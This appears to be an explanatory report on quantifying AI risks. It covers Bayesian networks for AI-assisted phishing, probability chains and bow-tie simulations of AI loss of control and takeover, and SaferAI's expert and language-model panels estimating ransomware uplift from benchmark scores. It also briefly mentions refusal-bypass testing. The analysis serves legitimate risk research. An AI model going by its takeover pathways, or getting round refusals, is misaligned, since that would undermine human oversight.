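Jackson and colleagues built their Bayesian network to make a loosely worded risk threshold measurable. Under their sample threshold, an AI system becomes an intolerable risk if it changes attackers' methods so much that defences fall behind, or if it shifts the threat landscape rapidly. They divide attackers' methods into six areas, such as finding software flaws and stealing passwords, and narrow one of them, social engineering, to phishing.

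The nodes on the attackers' side include the type of attacker, the AI system's command of language, the credibility of the bait and the use of deepfakes. The nodes on the defenders' side are email filtering, the rate at which defences detect attacks, and the speed at which defenders adapt. Each node has a small number of possible states, such as four for the growth in AI-enabled phishing. The final node in the example diagram is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

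Jackson and colleagues would fill the nodes for message quality using capability tests and attempts to get around a model's refusals. For the volume node, they would use counts of past attacks and studies of how much AI helps people of different skill levels. For defenders, they suggest measurements such as the average time to contain an attack. They would count expert opinion as equivalent to a certain number of observations.

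Suppose an expert thinks employees would open 30 percent of AI-written phishing emails, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of 20 observations, so that it counts as six openings out of 20. If a trial finds that employees open 54 of 100 emails, the combined estimate is 60 out of 120, or 50 percent. If the analyst had given the opinion the weight of 1,000 observations, the estimate would be 354 out of 1,100, or 32 percent. The weight is supposed to reflect the expert's own confidence, so an overconfident expert's opinion can outweigh a lot of data.

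Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues in which people clicked on 54 percent of the phishing messages from a fully automated AI system. The rate was about the same for messages from human experts and 12 percent for ordinary phishing messages. In 2022, Lohn and Jackson had modelled AI as matching human experts, at a rate of 30 percent, only under optimistic assumptions about its capabilities. Even that optimistic input was too low by 2024, at least under the conditions of one trial.

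The same trial shows why the network needs nodes for both attack and defense. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25 percent of phishing messages, with no false alarms. If a firm had a filter that good, about 28 of every 1,000 AI-written messages would get through, and employees would click on about 15 of them at a click rate of 54 percent. Without a filter, they would click on 120 of every 1,000 ordinary phishing messages.

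Evidence for the volume node is harder to interpret. The Anti-Phishing Working Group observed 1,130,393 attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020, but that five-year period began more than two years before ChatGPT came out. The FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing and related deception in 2024. Help Net Security reports that the number fell slightly in 2025, to 191,561. An analyst could use these figures to defend more than one of the node's four states.

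Jackson and colleagues describe the network as illustrative and do not report a probability that AI has crossed their threshold. They found plenty of information for small trial networks, but say that extracting and combining it would take much more work. They also say that no standard method exists for turning a test result into a probability, and warn that industry reports may exaggerate phishing to sell products. The example network ends at an opened email, so even with every node filled, an analyst would need further steps to estimate a loss in dollars.

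### Broad bands in place of exact probabilities

If the evidence cannot support an exact probability, an analyst can use a range of odds instead. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) take this approach in their adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind the *Reactor Safety Study*, to AI. They start with what a system can do, what it knows and what its surroundings allow it to do, and trace paths from there to harm with fault trees and event trees. For the likelihood of a scenario they propose the formula

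P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

In the method Murray and colleagues describe, the analyst places the likelihood in a band of odds and rates the severity on a scale from marginal to globally catastrophic. The bands span orders of magnitude, and a matrix combines the two ratings into one of ten risk levels.

Analysts who disagree on whether a probability is 3 or 5 percent can easily agree that it lies between 1 and 10 percent. But multiplying these bands quickly increases the uncertainty. If all three probabilities in the formula lie between 1 and 10 percent, the result can be anything from one in a million to one in a thousand.

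Broad bands are also a poor tool for measuring uplift. If AI raises a scenario's probability from 2 to 5.4 percent, the scenario becomes 2.7 times as likely but stays in the same band. A much smaller increase, from 9 to 11 percent, moves a scenario up a band. The bands are better for deciding which scenarios on a long list need a detailed risk model and which can wait. Murray and colleagues warn that such a systematic search may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

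### Putting numbers on loss of control

There are some records of cyber attacks, but no AI system has ever permanently taken power from humanity, so every probability in a risk model of that event is a judgement. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), by researchers from the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, turns Joseph Carlsmith's chain of six conditional probabilities into an interactive simulation. The first is the probability that it will be feasible to build AI systems that can plan and understand their strategic position, by 2070 in Carlsmith's version. The last is the probability that such systems, if they took over, would destroy or severely curtail humanity's potential.

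Carlsmith's own estimates multiply to about 5 percent. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy also asked other AI safety researchers to review his report and estimate each step, and their median result was 9.15 percent. A curve fitted to the reviewers' answers implies that about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17 percent and one in 20 above 27 percent. A few reviewers gave incomplete estimates because they did not accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem into steps, so the median leaves out some of the people who disagreed with him most.

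The researchers also found that when they replaced Carlsmith's six probabilities with wider and wider distributions, the median risk fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent. A simpler chain shows why. Suppose each of six steps has a 60 percent probability, which makes the total 4.7 percent. Now suppose the analyst thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 30 or 90 percent. The average for each step is still 60 percent, and the average total is still 4.7 percent as long as the steps are independent. But the median total falls to 2.0 percent, while a few combinations with very high totals keep the average up. Anyone deciding how much effort to put into prevention needs the average rather than the median.

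The effect reverses if the chain lists what must go right instead of what must go wrong. If humanity must solve six problems to survive, each with a 60 percent chance of success, the risk of catastrophe is 95.3 percent. The same added uncertainty raises the median risk to 98.0 percent.

The choice between the two chains reflects a disagreement. Nate Soares, a researcher who thinks aligning AI will be extremely difficult, argues that many groups are working towards powerful AI and any one of them could cause a catastrophe, so avoiding one requires many things to go right. Others reply that humanity has often got through earlier dangers without a complete plan, and that a list of things that must go right leaves out unplanned ways of surviving. The simulation cannot settle this because its structure assumes one of the two views. To compensate, users can blend the chain with rough historical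 analogies, but they choose the weights themselves.

A newer approach, from 2026, runs a Monte Carlo simulation of a bow-tie diagram using probabilities from published expert estimates. The diagram puts loss of control in the middle, with the routes to it on the left, the consequences on the right, and safeguards along the way. The estimates are judgements rather than data, since they concern something that has never happened, and many address a slightly different question from the one in the diagram.

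Simulation can also make such numbers look more certain than they are. Suppose there are six routes to loss of control, and the published estimates for each range from 1 to 3 percent, with 2 percent most likely. If a simulation draws the six values independently and adds them, the total averages 12 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 10.4 to 13.6 percent. The interval is narrow because high draws for some routes tend to offset low draws for others. But an expert who is too optimistic about one route is probably too optimistic about the others. If all six values rise and fall together, the interval widens to 7.9 to 16.1 percent. Even this wider interval assumes that the true values lie within the published ranges.

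A risk model like this can still help compare safeguards. In the example, halving the probability of one route lowers the total from 12 to 11 percent, while halving the failure rate of a safeguard that protects three routes lowers it to 9 percent, so effort is better spent on that safeguard. The comparison would come out the same if every route were twice as likely as the authors supposed, although the total would be 24 percent. A model filled with its authors' estimates can therefore help identify a scenario's structure and bottlenecks, but it cannot establish the level of risk. Identifying the bottlenecks also depends on getting the relative sizes of the inputs right. If a route that the safeguard does not protect actually had a probability of 20 percent, effort should go to that route instead.

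## Expert panels that turn benchmark scores into probabilities

A developer can count how many hacking puzzles an AI system solves, but nobody has measured how much more often a ransomware gang would succeed with that system's help. SaferAI asks cybersecurity specialists to estimate the increase. Their answers are still judgements, like the inputs to the loss-of-control models, but they come mostly from people outside the modelling team, and the team can see where the specialists disagree.

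An uplift study would be better evidence than expert estimates. Researchers could have some hackers attack a test network with AI and others without it, then compare how often they succeed. Murray and colleagues agree that such a study would be ideal, but they object that it is costly, that nobody could run a realistic one on state hackers who spy on weapons makers, and that it can test only existing AI systems. Experts can also give estimates for systems that nobody has built yet, although they are then extrapolating beyond anything they have seen.

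### From a benchmark score to a question

The experts read a description of one benchmark task, rather than a percentage score, and imagine an AI system for which this is the hardest task it can solve. They then estimate one factor in the risk model, such as a gang's chance of breaking into a network with that system's help. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues specify that the system solves this task more than nine times out of ten, solves everything easier, and usually fails at anything harder. They encourage experts to infer what else the system could do, since a gang would not need to solve that exact task.

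SaferAI looked at two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had a language model grade the answers. It also wanted benchmarks on which the best AI systems still scored well below the maximum, because a test that every new system passes can't distinguish between them. The team kept Cybench for factors that involve cryptography or the creative use of tools, and BountyBench for those that involve exploiting flaws in real software.

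The method needs a ranking of tasks by difficulty. Cybench has one, because its creators recorded how long the fastest human team took to solve each task. BountyBench has no reliable equivalent, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the lists, and asked a specialist to check part of the result.

Real AI systems don't always solve the easier tasks in such a ranking before the harder ones. The best system that Murray and colleagues could find on BountyBench, a coding agent from OpenAI, had solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in their list of 47. To convert this into a single level, they added the five ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder tasks. The experts' estimates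 therefore describe a different system from the one SaferAI applied them to, and it is hard to say which would help a gang more.

When they applied this rule to the human panel, which had considered only five of the tasks, they chose one that they rank 13th in their explanation but 16th in their full list. If 16th is correct, the rule should have led them to the much easier task ranked third, and the panel's estimate of the harm from AI at that time is probably too high.

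### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI collects the estimates with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds.

First, each expert studies the scenario alone, makes an initial estimate and writes down the reasons. The experts then meet to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and discuss the results, especially the factors they disagree on most. After the meeting, each expert makes a second estimate in private, and nobody has to change their answer or agree with the group. The researchers then combine the second estimates mathematically.

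The protocol also has experts give the four answers to which SaferAI fits its distributions: the lowest and highest plausible values, the best guess, and the expert's confidence in the range, from 50 to 100 percent. Experts give all four for each factor at each level of AI ability. SaferAI uses this format to reduce overconfidence. The stated confidence matters as much as the range. Suppose two experts both put a gang's chance of breaking into a network at 40 percent, with a range from 30 to 50 percent, but the first is 90 percent confident in the range and the second only 60 percent. Assuming a bell-shaped curve, the second expert's 90 percent range would run from about 20 to 60 percent.

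The range covers only uncertainty about the average, so experts should not widen it just because some firms have much better defences than others. Many security specialists have little experience of stating probabilities, so Murray and colleagues provide forecasting advice and practice questions.

### The pilot of March 2025

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the approach on one step of one cyberattack. In their scenario, criminals send carefully targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company, install malware, and steal data or money. The experts estimated the probability that the criminals succeed in creating and deploying the malware, given that the emails have worked. As a starting point, the experts were given a probability of 25 percent without AI, which professional forecasters had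 estimated in a separate study.

Murray and colleagues invited 20 specialists, of whom 11 accepted. Two of the 11 could not attend, and two others left after the first hour. The team excluded the answers of two people who misunderstood the question. The published estimates come from seven people for the first two tasks and five for the last three.

The two-hour workshop took place online. The organisers split the experts into two groups, separating colleagues from the same institution. For each of five Cybench tasks, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the description and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss, and two and a half minutes to revise. They gave a single probability each time, without a range.

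The table shows averages of the final estimates that Murray and colleagues published. The first column gives how long the fastest human team took on the hardest task the imagined AI system can solve.

| Hardest task solved | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
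| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a 30 to 35 percent chance of success with the AI systems of early 2025, and 40 to 65 percent with a system that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks. They also drew a smooth curve through the averages, which they say illustrates the trend but does not give exact probabilities.

For the hardest task, the three experts in group A gave 70, 70 and 75 percent, and the two in group B both gave 38 percent. The average, 58 percent, does not represent any expert's opinion. If the rest of the risk model stayed the same, group B's estimate would multiply expected harm by 1.5 and group A's by 2.9. The average depends mainly on how many experts from each group happened to stay until the end.

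Group A gave higher estimates because it thought that many criminal gangs have limited technical skills, so an AI system that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B replied that each puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware development involves many connected ones. It added that few criminals know how to use a language model effectively. Murray and colleagues call this disagreement the "inference gap", meaning the distance between what a test measures and what it implies about the real world. They suggest that group B's estimates could serve as a lower bound, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this, since the true uplift might be smaller than even the more cautious of two small groups believed.

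Discussion may have brought estimates closer together within each group while moving the two groups further apart. On the first task, one member of group B began at 75 percent and came down to 30 percent after talking to the others. On the fourth task, a member of group A rose from 40 to 55 percent, close to the 60 percent that the other two chose. But the groups' initial estimates already differed on the second task, after only one five-minute discussion, so the groups may have contained people with different views from the start.

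The experts also pointed out problems with the pilot. They wanted to know how good the victim's defences were, how much time the gang had, and whether the AI system could solve the task every time or only once. Some felt pressure to raise their estimates with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. SaferAI gave a later panel much more time and a more detailed scenario, but still described the AI system by the hardest task it could solve.

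### The ransomware scenario

The later study, from December 2025, covered a whole attack. Murray and colleagues described attackers using a scale adapted from the research organisation RAND. The scale rates hacking operations by operational capacity (OC), from OC1 to OC5. An OC1 attacker is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend. OC2 is one to three people with about $10,000, and OC3 is about ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million. OC4 covers leading institutions with strong hacking abilities, and OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

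The human panel considered a scenario in which an OC3 gang attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through a flaw in a website or other internet-facing system, steals files, encrypts the originals, and demands a ransom of around $100,000. It rents its ransomware from a larger criminal organisation, as many real gangs do.

The steps again come from MITRE ATT&CK, which has 14 objectives, or "tactics": reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, defence evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control, exfiltration and impact. The panel estimated probabilities for five of these and the probability that the victim pays. The table gives SaferAI's baseline for each step and the largest factor by which AI could raise it (100 percent divided by the baseline).

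| Step | Baseline | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access (entering the network) | 60% | 1.7 |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 50% | 2.0 |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 70% | 1.4 |
| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | 65% | 1.5 |
| Impact (encrypting the files) | 80% | 1.3 |
| Payment by the victim | 30% | 3.3 |

The other four of the ten factors were quantities: the number of gangs, the attempts each makes per year, the size of the ransom, and the victim's cost of recovery. To save time, SaferAI did not ask about steps with a baseline of at least 85 percent, such as collecting the files to steal. Perfect success at one such step would raise the total by at most 18 percent, though perfect success at two could raise it by as much as 38 percent.

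Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert considered five levels of AI ability for every factor, and so gave 50 sets of four answers in each of two rounds. They worked alone before and after an online workshop, where people with strong forecasting records led the discussion. The process takes weeks or months of part-time work, so SaferAI has done it for only one of its nine scenarios.

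### Where the experts disagreed

The experts' estimates varied far more for quantities than for probabilities. As the benchmark tasks became harder, the spread grew for quantities but stayed about the same for probabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that experts may be more uncertain about what very capable AI would mean for crime, but also note that probabilities can't exceed 100 percent.

Because of that limit and the baselines in the table, two experts who disagree completely about AI's effect on initial access can differ by a factor of only 1.7, as long as neither thinks AI makes the gang less likely to succeed. On the number of gangs, they can differ by a factor of ten or more. The smaller spread for probabilities is therefore weak evidence that experts understand those steps better, but it does mean that an analyst who wants to narrow the range of total harm should probably start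 with the quantities.

The experts disagreed about the number of gangs for reasons that had little to do with hacking skill. Some argued that the main obstacle for a new gang is gaining the trust of an established ransomware organisation. LockBit, one of the largest, had asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others thought that new gangs could work alone with old, freely available ransomware code, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. Their opponents replied that victims are more likely to pay a gang with a known name. On the number of attempts, the experts mostly accepted that AI could save gangs a lot of time, but were unsure whether gangs would use that time for more attacks, because more attacks attract more police attention.

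Murray and colleagues also examined whether experts were less certain when their opinions were unusual, since an expert who disagrees with eight well-informed colleagues has a reason to doubt the estimate and give a wider range. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranges always widened with distance from the average, and 0 would mean no such tendency. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

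At least one expert therefore gave ranges whose width had almost nothing to do with how far the estimates were from everyone else's. That expert may have been overconfident, but an expert with better information than the group would be right to give a narrow range far from the average. The calculation also ignores how confident experts said they were in their ranges. An expert who kept the same range but lowered the stated confidence from 90 to 60 percent would express more doubt without changing the correlation. As Murray and colleagues acknowledge, the whole group could be far from the truth, so the correlation cannot measure accuracy.

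Two sets of answers looked like mistakes. One expert, apparently without considering the baseline, gave a value with AI that was a third of it. Another gave the same estimate for a factor at all five levels of AI ability. Either answer could be right, since AI could hinder a gang or make no difference to a particular step, but Murray and colleagues suspect that experts did not always use all the information they had.

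Overstating a number by some factor moves a panel's mean more than understating it by the same factor. In the earlier invented example, AI raises the harm from ransom gangs to $27 million a year. If nine experts agree on this figure but one mistakenly enters a third of the intended number of gangs, that expert's total falls to $9 million and the panel's mean to $25 million. If the expert instead enters three times the intended number, the total rises to $81 million and the mean to $33 million. Careless errors in both directions would therefore tend to make the mean too high rather than cancel out.

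### Tasks that do not match the step

Several experts objected that the benchmark tasks had little to do with the step they were estimating. This made the chance that a victim pays one of the most disputed probabilities. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests negotiation, so the experts had to guess whether an AI system that is very good at hacking would also be good at extortion. Some thought AI could identify more damaging files, or help gangs that write poor English. Others said payment depends on company policy, and that professional negotiators working with the police would do better than any AI.

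One argument from the discussion is that a benchmark score may now be weaker evidence of a system's other abilities. Developers used to train language models mainly on huge collections of text, so a model that was better at programming was usually better at writing too. They now put more effort into training on technical problems that a computer can check. If that improves programming but not persuasion, a score on a hacking benchmark is weaker evidence of persuasive ability than it once was.

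A task's relevance can also matter more than its difficulty. In the ransomware panel, some experts thought that a task about a flaw in web server software would be more useful for initial access than harder tasks on other subjects. In the pilot, one expert judged that the third task had taken human teams longer than the second because it was tedious, and that a system able to solve the second would be more useful for writing malware. This may be why the pilot's average estimate did not rise between those two tasks, although the fastest human time rose from 42 to 123 minutes.

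Murray and colleagues accept that the lack of benchmarks for social engineering and some other steps limits their risk models. They also found that experts' estimates rose more steeply with task difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench. This may be because BountyBench is more relevant to the factors it was used for, or just because its five tasks cover a wider range of difficulty. In the pilot paper, Murray and colleagues conclude that more Cybench-type puzzles would not close the inference gap, and they recommend tests that more closely resemble the real step.

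### What agreement can prove

Both panels were convenience samples of people SaferAI could reach who were willing to take part, so agreement among them is weaker evidence of what most specialists think than agreement in a random sample would be. Nearly four in five of the experts SaferAI approached for the ransomware study did not take part, and they may have thought differently. People who expect AI to transform hacking may have been more interested in the study, and those who know most about current attacks may have been too busy to join.

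The panels were not fully independent of the project, since Pierre-François Gimenez was both an author of the pilot and a participant in it. The pilot also included two critics of benchmarks, Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda, who had argued that cyber evaluations fail to capture real risk.

Even randomly chosen experts could agree for the wrong reasons. Everyone on a panel reads the same scenario and starts from the same baseline, so an error in that material can affect all of their estimates. In a small SaferAI test of whether an expert would accept false figures, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity specialist 12 baseline probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three.

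The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person, and the team had warned him that some values might be false. His objections were also mild in two cases. When the team raised the chance of running malicious code from 50 to 85 percent, he called the figures "probably a little high" and suggested 60 percent. He might have suggested a lower number if he had not seen the false one.

Agreement is therefore better evidence that experts share an interpretation than that they are right. Disagreement can be more useful, because the experts' written reasons often identify something researchers could investigate. For example, if established criminal organisations control who can become a ransomware gang, better AI should add few new gangs, and most new attacks should come from existing ones. If skill is the main obstacle instead, police and security firms should see more unknown gangs working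 alone.

Both panels dealt only with cyber attacks. Murray and colleagues believe the method would also work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but they expect experts for biology to be harder to find because fewer people know both biology and AI.

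## Language models used in place of experts

The nine specialists on the ransomware panel produced 900 sets of answers over two rounds, all for one scenario. SaferAI had eight more scenarios and too few specialists with time to work through them, so Murray and colleagues prompted a language model to give the same kinds of estimates.

SaferAI notes that language models have shown reasonable skill at forecasting, and that estimating how a factor will change once AI reaches a given level is a type of forecast. It also argues that simulated experts would be useful even if they only matched human ones, because they are fast and cheap enough to supply far more estimates. SaferAI was able to compare them with human experts in only one scenario.

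### Five personas and one language model

All the simulated experts ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. Murray and colleagues wrote five personas for it: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona has a background, a way of analysing problems and a bias. The network defender, for example, is biased towards conservative estimates of what attackers can do.

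For each factor, the model received a persona and the baseline values. It was then prompted to break the benchmark task into the actions needed to solve it, rate their difficulty, and consider what else an AI system with that ability could do. The next steps were to make a first estimate of the factor, analyze what the stated range would imply, and then give final figures. The simulated experts considered ten tasks from each benchmark, twice as many as the human panel. With ten factors and five personas, that makes 500 sets of answers for a single scenario.

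Murray and colleagues ran only one round of estimates. In early trials, they combined the personas' estimates and ran a second round, but the quality hardly changed. Human experts usually learn something from each other's reasons, so this may mean that each persona's reasons added little to the others'.

One cybersecurity specialist then checked all the values for plausibility. A reviewer can catch an absurd figure this way, but a consistent bias is much harder to notice. If every estimate of the number of gangs were 30 percent too low, each one could still look reasonable.

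SaferAI also used Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score, 55 percent, to set the level of AI ability in late 2025. The simulated experts, all played by Claude, were therefore estimating how much a system about as capable as Claude would help criminals. If Claude tends to underrate or overrate that help, all five simulated experts probably share the error.

### Agreement with the human panel

Both panels covered ransomware against small firms. The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human estimates by at most 6 percent on average, and never by more than 15 percent. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70 percent.

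The difference in the total was much larger. In places, the human experts' estimate of the uplift was more than ten times the simulated experts'. This can happen because the risk model multiplies the estimates together. If a simulated panel's figures for the number of gangs and the attempts per gang are both 70 percent below the human figures, it predicts only 9 percent as many attacks (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), so the totals can differ by a factor of about 11 even if the panels agree on every probability.

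The close match on probabilities is also less impressive because the prompts supplied the baselines and a probability can't exceed 100 percent. Suppose human experts think AI would raise a gang's chance of entering a network from 60 to 70 percent, while simulated experts leave it at 60. The two estimates differ by 14 percent, which is within SaferAI's maximum, even though the panels disagree about whether AI helps at all.

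At the late-2025 level, the two panels judged somewhat different AI systems. The hardest Cybench task the system could solve had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes in the human panel's version and 43 minutes in the simulated panel's. But at the top of the scale, both panels considered the same tasks and the human panel's estimate of total uplift was again much higher, so the mismatch can't fully explain the gap between their estimates.

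It is hard to say which panel was closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues think the simulated totals may be systematically too low, but the human average depends heavily on a few very high estimates, which could also be wrong.

The simulated experts also disagreed less than the human experts did. The human panel had been divided on the chance that a victim pays, but nearly all the simulated experts said that payment depends on the victim's finances, backups and policies, and that AI would barely matter. They may be right, but an analyst who had only their answers would not learn that specialists consider the question open.

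Another difference was that the simulated experts' risk estimates sometimes fell as the tasks got harder. For instance, their most likely value for the chance of payment was 34 percent with the AI of late 2025 and 30 percent with AI that could solve the hardest tasks. This contradicts the premise in the instructions that a system able to solve one task could also solve all the easier ones.

Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have responded to how relevant a task was to the step, or judged its difficulty better than SaferAI did in its ranking. They also suspect that the human estimates rose so steadily partly because the human experts saw all the tasks at once.

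### Results for the nine scenarios

The table shows how expected annual harm changed from the baseline when attackers had unrestricted access to the best AI of October 2025. Attacker levels follow the OC scale, which runs from amateurs (OC1) to the most capable states (OC5).

| Scenario | Attacker | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, then redirecting a firm's invoice payments | OC1 | Largest rise |
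| Data theft using purchased passwords | OC2 | Rise |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | OC2 | Rise |
| Overloading a firm's online services | OC3 | Rise |
| Ransomware against small firms | OC3 | Rise |
| Ransomware against large firms | OC3 | Fall |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | OC4 | Rise |
| Sabotage of a multi-state power company | OC4 | Rise |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | OC5 | Fall |

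Harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for ransomware against small firms, so the other eight results rest on simulated experts alone.

The simulated experts attributed the large rise for phishing to AI's ability to write personalized emails and gather information about targets. For attacks on the larger power company, they wrote that current AI could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, but that a system able to solve every benchmark task probably could. Across the nine scenarios, the models estimated more harm with such a system than with the AI of late 2025. They showed no clear relation between the attackers' skill and the uplift.

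SaferAI paired the two ransomware scenarios and the two power company scenarios to see whether AI would let attackers move on to larger targets, but neither pair gives clear evidence that it would. For ransomware, the number of gangs attacking small firms rose, while the number attacking large firms hardly changed. For power companies, the number of attackers rose more for the large target, but successful attacks rose more for the small one.

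Murray and colleagues describe all these results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The dollar figures are too uncertain for that. For ransomware against small firms, the simulated experts' estimates with the AI of late 2025 imply a most likely total harm of about $103 million a year, with a 90 percent range from $9 million to $1.75 billion.

### Why estimated harm fell in two scenarios

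The simulated experts attributed the two falls to current AI tools, which they wrote could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. In the espionage scenario, all four main factors fell slightly, and these small reductions compound because the factors are multiplied together. If each of four factors falls by 5 percent, their product falls by about 19 percent.

Clumsy tools could hinder state hackers for a while, but hackers who notice this can stop using them, which would return the risk to its baseline. The simulated experts' own answers included the point that attackers at this level could probably limit the problem. Clumsy tools are therefore a weak reason to predict a lasting fall in risk.

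The other cause is that the simulated experts often replaced a skewed baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one, which can lower the mean even when the best guess rises. In the earlier example of the gangs' success rate, comparing the means gives an apparent uplift of about 0.7, while comparing the best guesses gives 1.05.

An analyst could check for this by keeping the shape of the baseline range and shifting it by the change in the best guess. If the fall disappears, the narrower range caused it.

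The same problem affects some of the scenarios in which harm rose. Individual factors also fell in the two OC2 scenarios and in the attack that overloads online services, but increases in other factors outweighed these decreases. The narrower ranges may therefore have made the uplift in those scenarios look smaller than the simulated experts' best guesses implied.

### Dividing the uplift among the factors

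A defender who knows that harm has risen also wants to know which factor caused the increase. This is hard to determine because a factor's effect depends on what else has already changed. In the running example, adding 50 gangs raises harm by $5 million if it is the first change, but by $9 million if it is the last, because each gang is by then doing more damage.

A Shapley value averages over these orders. For a factor i,

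φ(i) = average over all orders of [f(i and the factors before it) − f(the factors before it)]

Here f is the result when the listed factors have their values with AI and the rest stay at baseline. Averaged over the six possible orders of the three factors, the gangs and the success rate each contribute $6.9 million and the attempts contribute $3.2 million, which add up to the full $17 million increase.

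When f is the logarithm of harm, as Murray and colleagues prefer, a factor contributes the same amount in every order, namely the logarithm of its ratio:

ln 2.7 = ln 1.5 + ln 1.2 + ln 1.5

0.9933 = 0.4055 + 0.1823 + 0.4055

Dividing each term by the total gives the shares of 41, 18 and 41 percent mentioned earlier. The split in dollars is almost the same here.

If a factor falls, its logarithm is negative. Murray and colleagues then divide by the sum of the absolute values, so a share can be negative. Suppose AI lowered the gangs' success rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, while the other two factors rose as before. The shares would be 46 percent for the gangs, 21 percent for the attempts and −33 percent for the success rate. These shares do not measure the size of the uplift, because a factor can account for nearly all of a trivial change.

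No factor dominated across the nine scenarios. A factor that drove the uplift in one scenario often had little effect in another, or even reduced the harm. The number of attempts was never the largest contributor, which the simulated experts attributed to the attackers' limited infrastructure and the greater risk of drawing police attention. The most influential steps of an attack were entering the network, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights, reaching other machines and carrying out the final damage, but their influence followed no consistent pattern across scenarios.

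This result could change with different experts, since the experts simulated by Claude estimated much lower quantities than the human panel did. Suppose the simulated experts estimate 150 gangs and human experts would estimate 500. The ratio for the number of gangs would then be 5 instead of 1.5, and that factor's share of the uplift would be 73 percent instead of 41 percent. The finding that no factor dominates may therefore partly reflect Claude's low estimates.

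### Tests with other language models

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated both of SaferAI's expert studies with panels of five simulated experts, using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. There were two rounds, and a language model summarised the arguments between them. Both models' training data ended before SaferAI published the human estimates, so the models could not have memorised them. The work is not fully independent, since Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's study.

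Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panels to estimate it from the other systems' scores. Across three benchmarks, the correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the other systems' average score. But when Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the correlation disappeared or turned negative on two of the three benchmarks.

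The panels therefore made good use of the information they had about particular AI systems. They may not have equally good information about criminals, and there are no known answers for the factors that SaferAI's panels disagreed about most, such as how many new gangs would form.

In SaferAI's pilot study, by Murray and colleagues, the two groups of human experts differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Both language models were closer than that to group A, which expected more help from AI. GPT-5.1 differed from group A by 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.1, which gave higher estimates, differed by 12.8. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had resembled the more cautious human experts in the ransomware study, so simulated experts do not always lean towards low estimates.

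In the repeat of the ransomware study, the simulated panels again matched the human panels well on probabilities and less well on the numbers of gangs and attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 predicted large increases for very capable AI, while GPT-5.1's predictions were more cautious. Lorenz and Fritz compared medians, which a few very high human estimates barely affect, whereas SaferAI compared mean total harm. The closer match that Lorenz and Fritz found therefore doesn't show that simulated experts would reproduce the human panel's estimate of total harm.

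Lorenz and Fritz also found that four of the five simulated experts in each panel made the same mistake. The question was about how much a firm pays if it does pay. The briefing said that 30 percent of victims pay, and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The four experts multiplied these figures and started from $165,000. Since the risk model already includes the probability of payment, using their answers would have counted the 30 percent twice. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6 percent of the human median at every level of AI ability, and Claude Opus 4.1 exceeded it by up to 70 percent.

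The mistake was easy to correct once noticed. SaferAI's own simulated experts seem to have avoided it, since their most likely value for the ransom was about $627,000. Agreement among four out of five experts would normally make an estimate more credible, but here the four agreed on a misreading. Such an error is harder to notice in a scenario without a human panel.

Lorenz and Fritz also tried the method outside cybersecurity by repeating a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both language models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the specialists' figure. The two models' estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6. As with ransomware, the estimates diverged most on the questions that required the most extrapolation.

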